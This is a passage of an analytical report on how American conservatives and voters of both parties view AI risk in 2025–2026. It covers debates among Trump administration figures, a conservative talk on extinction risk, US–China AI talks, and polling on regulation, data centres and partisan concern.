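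Sacks cited a poll as evidence that the money had worked. In it, 83% of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. The comparison can't show what caused the difference, because China also has a different economy, press and government, any of which might affect how people answer a poll.

Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that if the donors had created the distrust, people would mostly fear what the donors fear, but they worry about cheating, bias and job loss instead. The poll in which voters named electricity costs as their biggest concern supports his argument. Adelstein also said that wealthy people's agreement that a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it". Sacks may be right that a small group of donors pays for much of the advocacy, but that doesn't show that the advocates are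 wrong. Left-wing writers make the same mistake when they dismiss warnings from AI executives as marketing.

### The case for speed

Andreessen's argument for AI optimism starts from economic growth, which he says can come from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Populations are starting to shrink and resources are limited, so he argues that only technology can keep growth going. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of its value, while everyone else gets the rest. Slowing AI would therefore mostly hurt the public. It would also lead to deaths from disease and car crashes that AI could have prevented, which he calls "a form of murder".

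People do die while they wait for useful inventions. Whether this settles the matter depends on what the delay achieves, and a rough calculation helps. Counting only people alive today, a delay saves more lives than it costs if:

Δp × N > L × T

Here Δp is the reduction in the probability of human extinction from the delay, N is the number of people alive, L is the number of lives AI would save each year, and T is the length of the delay in years. Suppose AI would save a million lives a year. With 8 billion people alive, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it reduces the probability of extinction by more than 1 in 8,000. If AI would prevent 30 million deaths a year, roughly half of all deaths worldwide, the threshold rises to about 0.4%.

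Adelstein says that even AI developers put the chance of extinction at a few per cent. If the chance is 3%, a delay would have to remove about an eighth of that risk to be justified. An accelerationist could reply that the real risk is far smaller, or that a delay wouldn't reduce it, but Andreessen makes neither argument.

Andreessen gives a proper argument about jobs, based on the principle of comparative advantage. Even someone who is best at everything gains by buying most things from others, because their own time is better spent elsewhere. He concludes that a free market guarantees high employment "regardless of the level of technology".

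The principle doesn't guarantee that people's work will pay well, which Andreessen's argument requires. Suppose an AI that costs $1 an hour to run can write 100 reports in that time, while a person can write one. The AI's owner might still hire the person and use the AI for something more valuable. But the owner would never pay more than a cent for a report, since the AI could produce one for that, so the person would earn at most a cent an hour. Andreessen's answer is that human wants are infinite, which would keep demand for AI high and might keep AI expensive. That works as long as computing power stays scarce.

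In Paris, Vance asserted without argument that AI "will never replace human beings" and said that industry leaders who fear it will replace workers miss the point.

Andreessen also appeals to the record of past alarms. He blames the precautionary principle for stopping the spread of civilian nuclear power. Under that principle, roughly, people should hold a technology back until they know it is safe. In 1973 President Nixon called for 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000, most of which America never built. The example is strong because it shows that excessive caution also has victims, even if they are hard to identify. But some past alarms were right, including those about asbestos and leaded petrol. The record also can't include a technology that killed everyone, because there would be no survivors to record it.

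Many techno-optimists believe that America is in a race with China and that any hesitation could lose it the century, according to The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right*. Sacks has warned that pessimism could make America lose the race, Fortune (2026) reports. But winning wouldn't help if the winner couldn't control what it had built, so optimists who rely on the race argument also need to answer the safety argument. Some of them also seem to fear Chinese AI somewhat less than the race argument suggests. Sacks and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, both support selling advanced AI chips to Chinese customers, which many conservative China hawks oppose.

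Vance's best argument in Paris was that regulation protects large companies from small ones. Complying with a rule costs a start-up about as much as it costs a large company, which can more easily afford it. He cited the European Union's data-protection law, under which some smaller firms had blocked European users. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* welcomed the speech as a defence of "permissionless innovation", the idea that inventors shouldn't have to ask before they try something.

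This is a specific objection to regulation, though it leaves open how dangerous AI is. It is also a weaker objection to rules that apply only to the companies with the most powerful models. Sacks made a related complaint in August 2026, when he accused Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American vehicle-licensing offices known for slow bureaucracy. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that many industries thrive under safety regulation.

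Sacks also gave the most direct answer to an argument for catastrophic risk. In an August 2025 post, which Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprints in full, he disputed the theory of rapid take-off. According to that theory, an AI that can improve itself becomes better at improving itself, so the first company to build one leaves its rivals behind and soon has a superintelligence. Sacks pointed out that the leading models had similar scores, that companies kept overtaking one another, and that models were developing different strengths. He reasoned that none of this should happen if one of them had taken off.

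He was right that no company had pulled away, and he conceded that this could change. But a believer in take-off would also expect a close race until AI can do most of the work of AI research, so his evidence shows only that take-off hadn't started. His argument also addresses only the danger that one company ends up with all the power. Five companies with similar models could each lose control of one, and competition might make them less careful.

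Sacks considers another disaster more likely, in which corporations and the state combine to use AI for censorship and control. So he does worry about AI, but mostly about the people who would run it. In the same post he called predictions of mass job loss overhyped, because models needed heavy prompting and people had to check their output. That described many systems reasonably well in 2025, but it was bound to become outdated quickly, and the following year Piper's Claude needed only a few sentences of plain English.

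### The call to slow down

In September 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies were among those asking for caution. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned and warned publicly that companies were building superhuman minds without understanding what those minds want. Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar (2026) report in *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google then backed a coordinated slowdown. More than 1,000 AI researchers had signed a statement in favour of one.

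The administration mostly responded by questioning their motives. Speaking to reporters in Ireland the next day, Trump blamed "negative forces" for raising "things that won't happen", according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He didn't say who the forces were or why those things wouldn't happen. He acknowledged that "we can put guardrails", but didn't name any, and repeated that "whoever wins AI wins".

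A day later, Trump was blunter. The Daily News' *Trump calls AI risks a ‘hoax,’ claims ‘conspiracy’ against AI, data centers* (2026) quotes a post in which he called the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX", and he attributed efforts to limit the technology to a "SICK conspiracy". He also said he was a sufficient guardrail, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, thought Trump had recast the safety debate in starkly personal terms. In these statements, Trump doesn't address any argument that AI is dangerous, and they fit the claim that optimists dismiss the risks better than the optimists' other texts do.

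Trump did ask one useful question, which was why the bosses of AI companies would ever want to be regulated (Stan, 2026, *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*). They might be frightened of what they are building, or want rules that keep competitors out, or both. A regulator who suspected they wanted to keep competitors out could write the rules to prevent that.

CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* reports that Sacks, who by then chaired the president's council of science advisers, told the network that "this is becoming a panic". In the same week he suggested that somebody had "orchestrated" Coxon's resignation, according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026). Coxon said that he had acted on his own, and in any case his argument about minds that nobody understands doesn't depend on who helped him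 publicise it.

But Sacks also made a substantive case about policy. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) describes his advice to the two companies. If they didn't want superintelligence, he wrote, the easiest way to avoid it was "for you to agree not to build it". He said they needed neither a government approval process nor an exemption from antitrust law, which would let them "form a cartel". In his view, product liability, which makes companies pay for the harm their products cause, already gave them a reason to be careful.

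Liability works for many ordinary accidents but badly for catastrophes, because no company can pay out more than it is worth, and after an extinction nobody could sue. Sacks's advice on antitrust also has a problem. A company that slows down alone loses customers to the others, which is why the companies wanted to act together. But an agreement among rivals to hold back a product is close to what antitrust law forbids, so they had reason to want permission first. Sacks's worry about a cartel is still sensible. Ossowski (2026), in *Trump Smashes the 'Paced' Frontier AI Race*, a column on the conservative site Townhall, also defended open competition against a slowdown led by the biggest firms.

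Industry leaders also disagreed. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) relays a Guardian report that Amodei repeated his call for slower development at a San Francisco conference, while Huang argued the opposite, saying to "run as fast as you can". Both men had commercial interests. Nvidia sells chips that might go unsold in a slowdown, and Anthropic might gain from rules that its smaller competitors would struggle to meet.

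Altman was optimistic about superintelligence but supported slowing down, while a Republican president who says little about how AI works wanted to go faster. Knowing only that a person was optimistic about AI, worked in the industry, or voted Republican wasn't enough to predict which side they would take.

### Three camps on the right

The American Conservative divides the right into three camps. It calls the first the Skeptics, who tend to come from the religious and populist right. They fear that AI will put Americans out of work, concentrate power in a small elite, and harm children and local communities. Many remember how globalisation destroyed factory jobs, and many draw on Christian social thought, including a recent papal encyclical on the dangers of AI. They usually want limits on particular uses, such as children's access to chatbots, or on building data centres.

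Three well-known Republicans show the range of this camp. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, a committed populist, has made opposition to AI increasingly central to his political identity. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida, who is closer to the party establishment, voices similar concerns. Steve Bannon warns of "technofeudalism", in which rich technology companies rule over ordinary Americans, a fear that brings him close to Bernie Sanders. The three men's concerns are mostly about everyday harms and who holds power. Brad Littlejohn, who advises a socially conservative group on AI policy, comes closer to describing catastrophic risk when he compares AI to a runaway train whose builders "can't tell us where this is going".

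The second camp, the techno-optimists, includes Andreessen and Sacks. It is the smallest camp, but it has money and friends in government. The magazine suggests that the camp's most eloquent spokesman is probably Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI. Ball has described AI as a train "that can lay down its own tracks".

Ball is more candid about the downside than Andreessen. He writes that America's future is exciting but also "harder to predict than ever before, and perhaps more fraught", and that the country is unlikely to keep perfectly to the line between chaos and useful change. He expects some chaos, and a reader may think he accepts too much of it.

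Most elected Republicans belong to the third camp, which broadly favours business and opposes regulation but has no strong views on AI. The magazine thinks Senator Ted Cruz of Texas reached this position after weighing the competing interests, while others have never given the subject much thought. These politicians usually side with the techno-optimists but make easy concessions. On data centres, for example, they ask companies to pay extra for electricity but avoid supporting tougher restrictions. House Speaker Mike Johnson took a similar position in September, when he said he wanted "some guardrails" so that AI "doesn't run away", but no panic and no loss of America's lead over China.

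The magazine admits that the three camps are a simplification. The Skeptics and the techno-optimists are each divided over whether the government should own shares in AI companies. Still, the charge of dismissing risk applies mainly to Trump and part of the techno-optimist camp, and it doesn't apply to Hawley or Bannon.

### Geoffrey Miller's talk to conservatives

Few people have tried to persuade the populist right specifically that AI could cause human extinction. Geoffrey Miller, a conservative psychology professor, tried in September 2025 at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington, which had about 1,200 registered attendees, including government staff. He thought that most campaigners for AI safety leaned left and were neglecting possible allies in the party in power.

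Miller argued that superintelligence would ruin five things his audience cared about: survival, education, work, marriage and religion. He dealt with extinction first and fairly briefly, because he had found that many people seem "weirdly unconcerned" by it. He spent the rest of the talk on what would happen if the technology worked as its makers hope.

Miller compared AI systems to immigrants who would never assimilate and would take every job. Economists expect new jobs to replace the old ones, but Miller replied that AI would learn the new jobs faster than people could. He said families would then live on welfare funded by AI companies, for as long as the companies chose to pay. His reply challenges the assumption in Andreessen's case that people will always have something worth selling.

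Miller also answered the argument about China. In an ordinary arms race, each country is better off with the weapon whatever the other does, so neither can safely stop. He thinks superintelligence is different because it would destroy the country that built it along with everyone else. In his view, the two countries are "racing off a cliff", and once both realise it, neither has a reason to cheat on an agreement to stop. His argument holds if both governments are convinced of the danger, but a government that thinks disaster unlikely would still be tempted to build in secret. Trump's posts a year later suggest that convincing them would be hard.

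Miller reported that the talk went well, with good questions, a lot of follow-up from conservative media, and an interview with a contributor to Bannon's programme, *War Room*. Other speakers at the conference also raised AI, including Hawley, who spoke about unemployment. But nobody surveyed the audience, and people who attend a session on AI and the American soul may already be worried.

Some of the objections to Miller came from people who share his concern about AI. One commenter thought Miller was being manipulative by talking as though he shared the audience's fear of atheism and genetic engineering. Miller replied that he is now an agnostic and accepts modest genetic selection, but that many atheists in AI safety have been too dismissive of religion to reach religious people.

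### The talks with China

The American Conservative doubts that Trump's views on AI are deeply rooted, and says that optimists and sceptics are both trying hard to win over his White House. Sacks's departure as czar had also left something of a gap there. Events after September give the magazine's judgement some support. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that, after Trump met President Xi Jinping that month, the United States announced regular talks on AI and a channel for dealing with incidents.

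The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China's account called for AI to remain "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in November 2026 that no written statement contained that agreement.

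Trump may not have changed his mind, since he had also mentioned guardrails in September, a day before he called the danger a hoax. But if he believed that only conspirators wanted limits on AI, he would have little reason to negotiate them with China. By early December, the administration was treating the risks of AI more seriously in its diplomacy than Trump had in his posts.

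## The claim that worry about AI crosses party lines

Many people who study American opinion think that voters agree about AI more than their politicians do. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) began *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, their Associated Press story on the September AP-NORC poll, by saying that worries about AI "cross party lines". Matt Levendusky, a political scientist who works on surveys for the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, called concern about AI "bipartisan" and contrasted it with the polarisation on almost every other issue.

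Campaigners for limits on AI have reason to hope that worry about AI crosses party lines, because a law that both parties want is easier to pass and harder to repeal. Some speak of a coalition running from Steve Bannon to Bernie Sanders. According to the title of one forum post, US liberal and conservative voters hate AI and data centres "in roughly equal amounts". Someone replied with a list of polls and said that Democrats seem to dislike data centres more, by 10 to 20 points.

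The claim can mean that most people in both parties give a worried answer or, more strongly, that party makes little difference to the answer. Commentators sometimes assert the stronger claim with evidence only for the weaker one. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse*, an article about Annenberg's spring survey, says that Democrats, independents and Republicans want more regulation "in roughly equal measure" and that the party gap "shrinks to almost nothing", although 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought the government had done too little.

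The article compares that result with gaps of up to 76 points on other issues, but those come from a different question, about whether Kamala Harris would have handled each issue better than Trump. On that question, the gap for AI regulation was 65 points, which is still large, though it was the smallest of the eight issues.

### The September poll

AP-NORC also asked in its poll of 24 to 28 September 2026 how important various aims should be in the government's approach to AI. About 8 in 10 adults said keeping AI under human control was extremely or very important, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. According to Labow, similar shares of Democrats and Republicans gave these answers. The parties also agreed about promoting innovation, though only about half of all adults rated it that highly.

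The parties differed on other aims. Democrats were more likely to care about minimising environmental harm, and Republicans about competing with countries such as China. Ortutay and Sanders add that Republicans were more likely to care about growing the economy. The parties were also 22 points apart on whether AI is developing too fast.

The agreement on human control is real, but it is easy to reach because hardly anyone wants AI to escape human control and the question includes no tradeoff. Marc Andreessen, who expects people to stay in control anyway, could answer "extremely important" and still want companies to build AI as fast as they can. Someone who wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence could give the same answer.

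Saying AI is moving "too fast" goes further than saying it is worrying, because the obvious remedy is to slow down, and Trump had publicly opposed a slowdown earlier that month. A question about speed also misses some kinds of worry. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican in New Mexico, told the Associated Press that people will overuse AI, lose personal connections and grow lazy. But she expects any new technology to speed up, and said "the speed doesn't really bother me". If many Republicans think as she does, the 22-point gap exaggerates how much less they worry than Democrats. One interview can't show how common her view is, but other pollsters have asked about risk directly.

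### Risk, hope and regulation

The best evidence for the strong claim is *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey of 2,519 adults conducted online from 7 to 16 October 2025. It found that 85% of Democrats, 84% of Republicans and 87% of independents thought AI would be at least somewhat risky for society. More than a third of each group chose "somewhat risky", which is a mild answer, but similar shares of Democrats (49%) and Republicans (47%) chose one of the two strongest answers.

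Most people in both parties also thought AI would be at least somewhat beneficial. Eom and colleagues put the Republican figure at 84% in their text, but the figures in their table add up to 76%, close to the Democrats' 75%. So people who call AI risky often expect it to do good as well. The researchers told respondents that AI includes self-driving cars, music recommendations and military systems, so people may have had very different risks in mind. The survey is also over a year old and predates much of the 2026 argument about data centres and slowing AI development.

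The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 adult citizens, conducted between 16 June and 19 July 2026. The survey asked about 13 separate areas of life, which shows where the parties differ, and repeated the centre's spring question about AI's overall effect on the country over the next decade. On the overall question, 41% of Democrats expected a negative effect, compared with 36% of Republicans. With the survey's design effect of 1.67, the margin of error on that 5-point gap is about 7 points, so there may be no real difference.

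A gap this small also depends on how the pollster sorts people into parties. In the May version of the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring survey results, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 47% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans expected a negative effect, a gap of 12 points. In August the centre republished the results with the same respondents sorted slightly differently, and the gap fell to 7 points.

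Views on particular areas vary much more. Majorities of both parties expected AI to harm personal privacy (74% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans) and children's safety online (66% and 57%). For employment the figures were 66% and 50%, and for the environment 58% and 37%. The environment divided Americans by party long before AI did, and many people are probably applying their existing views to the new technology. Medical research was the only area where most people were hopeful, and in the spring the same share of each party, 57%, expected AI to help.

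AP-NORC found that both parties want the government to protect workers from AI, but Republicans are less likely to worry about losing work to it themselves. In the spring, Annenberg asked people with jobs whether they worried about losing work or hours to AI, and 50% of Democrats did, compared with 32% of Republicans.

The summer survey also asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI. Among Democrats, 80% said "too little", compared with 58% of Republicans, a gap of 22 points with a margin of error of about 7. Shawn Patterson Jr., an analyst at the centre, had said of similar figures in the spring that the demand for regulation "is not a partisan issue". That is true in that most Republicans share the demand, but Republicans were also more than twice as likely as Democrats to think the current amount was about right, by 31% to 12%.

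The parties do agree in rejecting the view that AI has too many rules. Only 8% of Democrats and 9% of Republicans said the government had done too much. Few Republican voters seem to think the country already has the burdensome regulation that JD Vance and David Sacks warn against.

A more specific proposal also won majorities in both parties. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group that favours stricter rules for AI, polled 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026 about a government-run "formal review process" for the most advanced models before their wide release. Cervantes reports that 76% of Democrats, 64% of Republicans and 63% of independents supported it. An advocacy group chooses which questions to ask and which answers to publicise, so its results deserve more caution than Annenberg's. Trump had signed an order eight days earlier that asked companies to submit models voluntarily,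 so a Republican could support "review" and think that Trump had already arranged it.

### When caution has a price

A Democratic firm and a Republican firm direct Fox News polls together, which makes a slant towards either party less likely. From 12 to 15 December 2025, they asked 1,001 registered voters whether the top priority of American AI policy should be rapid advancement, to keep a lead over China and other nations, or careful development, to address risks and effects within the United States (Fox News, 2025). Voters chose careful development by 80% to 19%. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, gives no party percentages but reports majorities for caution "across the board", with Democrats keener on it than Republicans.

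The careful option sounds sensible and has no stated drawback. Napolitan News Service (2026), which publishes polls by the pollster Scott Rasmussen, asked a question that included a drawback. On 9 and 10 March 2026, it asked 1,000 registered voters whether it was riskier to let companies develop AI with limited regulation or to impose strict rules that might let a country like China take the lead. Only 43% thought limited regulation was riskier, while 33% chose strict rules and 23% weren't sure.

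Unusually, Republicans were the more worried party on that question, by 48% to 42%. With about 400 voters from each party, the margin of error would be around 7 points, so the order could be due to chance. Still, the warning about China evidently didn't push Republicans strongly towards lighter rules, even though they care more about competing with China in other polls.

Fox News asked a simpler question in a poll of 1,001 registered voters from 17 to 20 April: what was their overall opinion of AI? *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reports that 53% of Republicans were favourable and 61% of Democrats were unfavourable. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that liberal and conservative voters hate AI equally.

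People who like AI can still want it regulated. A month later, from 15 to 18 May, Fox News asked 1,002 registered voters whether AI regulation should prioritise protecting the public or promoting innovation. In *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*, Balara (2026) reports that 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans chose protecting the public. The gap between age groups was much wider, with 66% of voters under 30 choosing protection, compared with 88% of those aged 65 and over.

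### Data centres

Data centres are the clearest case of agreement that led to votes, partly because opinion hardened so quickly. In January 2026 many Americans had no firm view. Pew Research Center's *How Americans view data centers’ impact in key areas* (2026) reports a survey of 8,512 adults from 20 to 26 January. In it, 39% said data centres were mostly bad for the environment and 4% said mostly good, and the result for home energy costs was similar. For local jobs, 25% said mostly good and 15% said mostly bad. Techstrong.it's *Poll Shows Mixed U.S. Sentiment Toward Data Centers’ Role in Communities* breaks down the environmental result by party, with 50% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans saying mostly bad.

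Gallup first asked about building AI data centres locally in a survey from 2 to 18 March. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that 70% were opposed, 48% strongly. Techstrong.it's *Survey Reveals Emerging Backlash Against Nearby Data Centers* reports that 56% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans were strongly opposed. Annenberg's spring survey covered the same weeks and found only 49% opposed, probably because it offered a middle option, which 30% chose and Gallup didn't offer. Many people in March were probably leaning against data centres without caring very much.

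By the summer more people had made up their minds. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) puts opposition at 61%, up 12 points in four months. It rose from 39% to 54% among Republicans and from 57% to 69% among Democrats. With majorities of both parties opposed, the weak form of the claim had become true of data centres by mid-2026, though the party gap had only narrowed from 18 points to 15.

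Other summer polls found the same pattern at different levels:

- Ipsos' *Where Republicans and Democrats stand on AI data centers*, published in June, found Republicans more supportive than Democrats but still more likely to oppose data centres than to support them. Support in both parties fell further when the question was about their own community.
- Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* reports a July poll by Politico and Public First, in which 53% of Harris voters and only 33% of Trump voters opposed a data centre within three miles of home.
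- TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll* (2026) cites a mid-August poll of 2,045 registered voters by Embold Research, in which 75% were opposed. Subtracting opposition from support gave minus 75 among Democrats and minus 43 among Republicans.

The last gap is 32 points in net scores, which roughly double the difference in opposition. If nobody is undecided, each person who moves from support to opposition changes the net score by two, because one side loses a person and the other gains one. The gap in opposition would therefore be about 16 points, in line with the other polls.

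People disagree about whether opposition to data centres is opposition to AI or to large buildings. *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) is from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank friendly to the technology industry. It quotes Seb Wride of Public First, who ran its August survey of 2,007 adults. He thinks data centres have become the front line of an "otherwise intangible argument about how fast to move on AI".

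The Annenberg Public Policy Center's figures count against this. Opposition to data centres rose 12 points while views of AI's effect on the country and of regulation stayed flat. Heavy AI users were also much less gloomy about AI than non-users, but nearly as many opposed a local data centre (60%, compared with 64%). Wride could still be right about the most committed campaigners, but local drawbacks look like the better explanation for most people's opposition.

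Agreement across parties may have turned into votes on data centres because people can vote the same way on a ballot measure for different reasons. Pew found that under a third of Republicans thought data centres were mostly bad for the environment, but by summer over half of them opposed one nearby. Some presumably cared more about electricity bills or distrusted the companies. They could oppose a data centre without sharing Democrats' views on the climate or anyone's views on superintelligence.

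Monterey Park in California was probably the first city to ban data centres permanently by ballot initiative, on 2 June, as Cervantes notes. By the summer, New York, under a Democratic governor, and Texas, under a Republican one, had both paused permits for large data centres. On 3 November, voters sided against data centres in nearly every local measure. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026) gives CNBC's count of 41 measures in 10 states. Capital B reported the same month that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution. All this happened even though Trump had attacked communities that block data centres.

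The results are strong evidence that opposition is more than talk, but weaker evidence about party. Ballots are secret, and a local total doesn't show how each party voted. It does set a minimum. If a fraction r of the voters are Republicans and a fraction y of all voters back a restriction, the share of Republicans who backed it is at least:

(y − (1 − r)) / r

Suppose 60% of a town's voters are Republicans and 70% of all voters back a ban. Even if every non-Republican backed it, they would make up only 40% of the electorate, so the other 30% must be Republicans, which is at least half of the town's Republicans. In a town with equal numbers of Republicans and others, a 60% vote for a ban would show only that at least a fifth of Republicans backed it. It therefore takes a lopsided vote in a strongly Republican town to support the cross-party claim. The towns that voted are also not a random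 sample, since these measures reached the ballot where people already cared about the issue.

### Shared aims, different means

The party gap ranges from zero to 22 points, depending on the question. In the table, a minus sign means more Republicans than Democrats gave that answer.

| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited regulation is a bigger risk than strict rules | 42% | 48% | −6 | Napolitan News Service, March 2026 |
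| AI will help medical research | 57% | 57% | 0 | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 |
| AI is at least somewhat risky for society | 85% | 84% | 1 | Eom and colleagues, October 2025 |
| AI's effect on the country will be negative | 41% | 36% | 5 | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 |
| Protecting the public comes before innovation | 83% | 77% | 6 | Balara, May 2026 |
| AI will harm privacy | 74% | 65% | 9 | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 |
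| The government should review advanced models before release | 76% | 64% | 12 | Cervantes, June 2026 (advocacy group's poll) |
| Oppose a local data centre | 69% | 54% | 15 | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 |
| AI will harm employment | 66% | 50% | 16 | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 |
| The US should coordinate AI rules with other countries | about 60% | about 40% | about 20 | Balara, May 2026 |
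| The government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | 22 | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 |
| AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 | Labow, September 2026 |

Arithmetic partly explains some of the small gaps. If two parties of equal size average 80% on a question, the gap between them can't exceed 40 points, because neither can go above 100%. If they average 50%, the gap can reach 100 points. Pollsters who ask about aims that almost everyone shares will therefore tend to find agreement between the parties.

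In the May Fox News poll, large majorities of both parties wanted regulation to protect the public first, but the same voters split over whether the United States should coordinate with other countries or act independently. Six in 10 Democrats chose coordination, and six in 10 Republicans chose independence. This disagreement is secondary for people who mainly fear deepfakes or job losses, but central for those who fear a race to build superintelligence, since a country that slows down alone may lose the race.

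Views about government seem to matter here as much as views about AI. Ipsos found Republicans more likely to want a smaller government role in data centres. In Annenberg's spring survey, 57% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans wanted the federal government to take the lead on regulating AI, and over a third of Republicans weren't sure who should. Eom and colleagues found that 54% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans favoured federal funding for AI research. If the more worried party simply wanted less AI, fewer Democrats than Republicans would favour that funding.

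Voters disagree about who should regulate AI, even leaving party aside. In the December Fox News poll, in which 80% favoured careful development, 28% trusted the technology industry most to regulate AI, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. Another 11% wanted no regulation. A member of Congress could truthfully claim to share the public's caution while voting against every bill meant to act on it.

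## How Republicans and Democrats changed places between 2021 and 2026

In 2023 Republicans were the more worried party. Only a question repeated in the same words can show how that has changed, because wording can affect the answers as much as party does. Few pollsters have asked the same question about AI for long and published the answers by party. Pew Research Center has, with a question it first asked in November 2021 and last asked in June 2026.

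### Pew's concern question

The table gives the share of people who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. A minus sign again means that more Republicans than Democrats gave this answer. Each party includes people who lean towards it.

| Survey | All adults | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 31% | about 45% | about −14 |
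| July–August 2023 | 52% | 46% | 59% | −13 |
| June 2025 | 50% | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| June 2026 | 52% | 56% | 49% | 7 |

Most of the party figures come from *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025). It gives the three earlier Democratic figures and puts Republicans at 50% in 2025, down 9 points from 2023, which implies 59% in 2023. The June 2026 split comes from *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), which compares five surveys.

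The 2021 Republican figure of about 45% is an estimate. Tech Brew (2025) reports that Republicans were about 15 points more likely than Democrats to be concerned in both 2021 and 2023, which would put them at about 46% in 2021. As a rough check, the average of the two party figures is within a point of the figure for all adults in each of the three later surveys. If that also held in 2021, Republicans would have been at 43%, so the estimate should be close.

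The national figure barely changed while the parties swapped positions. According to Pew Research Center, it was 52% in 2023, 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in 2026. Democrats in 2026 were close to where Republicans had been in 2023, and Republicans were close to where Democrats had been.

Which party moved more depends on the starting year. The change in the gap is the change among Democrats minus the change among Republicans:

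- From 2023 to 2026: 10 − (−10) = 20 points
- From 2021 to 2026: 25 − 4 = 21 points, using the estimate for 2021

Republicans are less concerned about AI than they were in 2023, but slightly more concerned than in 2021. Democrats are much more concerned than in 2021, and their concern has risen since 2023 by as much as Republicans' has fallen.

The 2021 figures may be less reliable because Pew worded the question differently that year, though the wording doesn't seem to have made much difference overall. The 2021 question referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and gave "recognizing speech or pictures" as examples of what they do, which may have made AI sound less worrying. Pew had dropped that introduction by December 2022, when concern was 38%, only a point higher than in 2021. The change could still have affected one party more than the other.

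The big jump in concern came afterwards, from 38% to 52% in under eight months. OpenAI had released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and by the following summer 33% of adults had heard a lot about AI, up 7 points from December. Pew Research Center found that concern outweighed excitement in every major demographic group that summer. Even among adults under 30, 42% were more concerned than excited, while 17% were more excited than concerned. Many people had probably barely thought about AI when they answered in 2021, so 2023 is the better baseline for a settled party difference.

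The 2026 gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If about 1,650 of Pew's 3,488 respondents belonged to each party, the margin of error on the 7-point gap is about 4 points. The 5-point rise among Democrats since 2025 is also slightly larger than its margin of error. The 1-point fall among Republicans could easily be noise, so only the Democrats' figure clearly changed in the last year of the series.

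The membership of each party also changes between surveys. The share of Republicans who are worried about AI falls when a worried Republican becomes an independent or an unworried person joins the party, even if neither has changed their view of AI. Pew's published percentages can't separate these moves from real changes of opinion.

Pew found a 7-point partisan gap in June 2026, and only three months later AP-NORC found a 22-point gap on whether AI is developing too fast. Because the polls were so close together, most of the difference probably comes from what the pollsters asked.

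### Fear of extinction

Pew asks about concern over AI in general. In 2023 other pollsters asked about the most extreme danger, and again the right was somewhat more worried. In an Ipsos poll that spring, 70% of Trump voters and 60% of Biden voters agreed that AI could threaten humankind. Business Insider reported that evangelical Christians, who lean Republican, were also more likely than others to agree strongly that AI can be dangerous for society (32% to 24%).

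Another poll found a smaller difference. WIOD's *Poll* (2023), a Miami radio station's report on an August YouGov survey of registered voters, reports that 78% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats thought AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. In a poll of ordinary size, a 3-point gap is weak evidence of a real difference between the parties.

A person can agree that AI *could* threaten humanity while thinking it very unlikely. YouGov has also asked how concerned people are that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". This question is better for tracking opinion because YouGov has repeated it. In April 2023, 19% of 20,810 adults were very concerned and 27% were somewhat concerned (YouGov, 2023).

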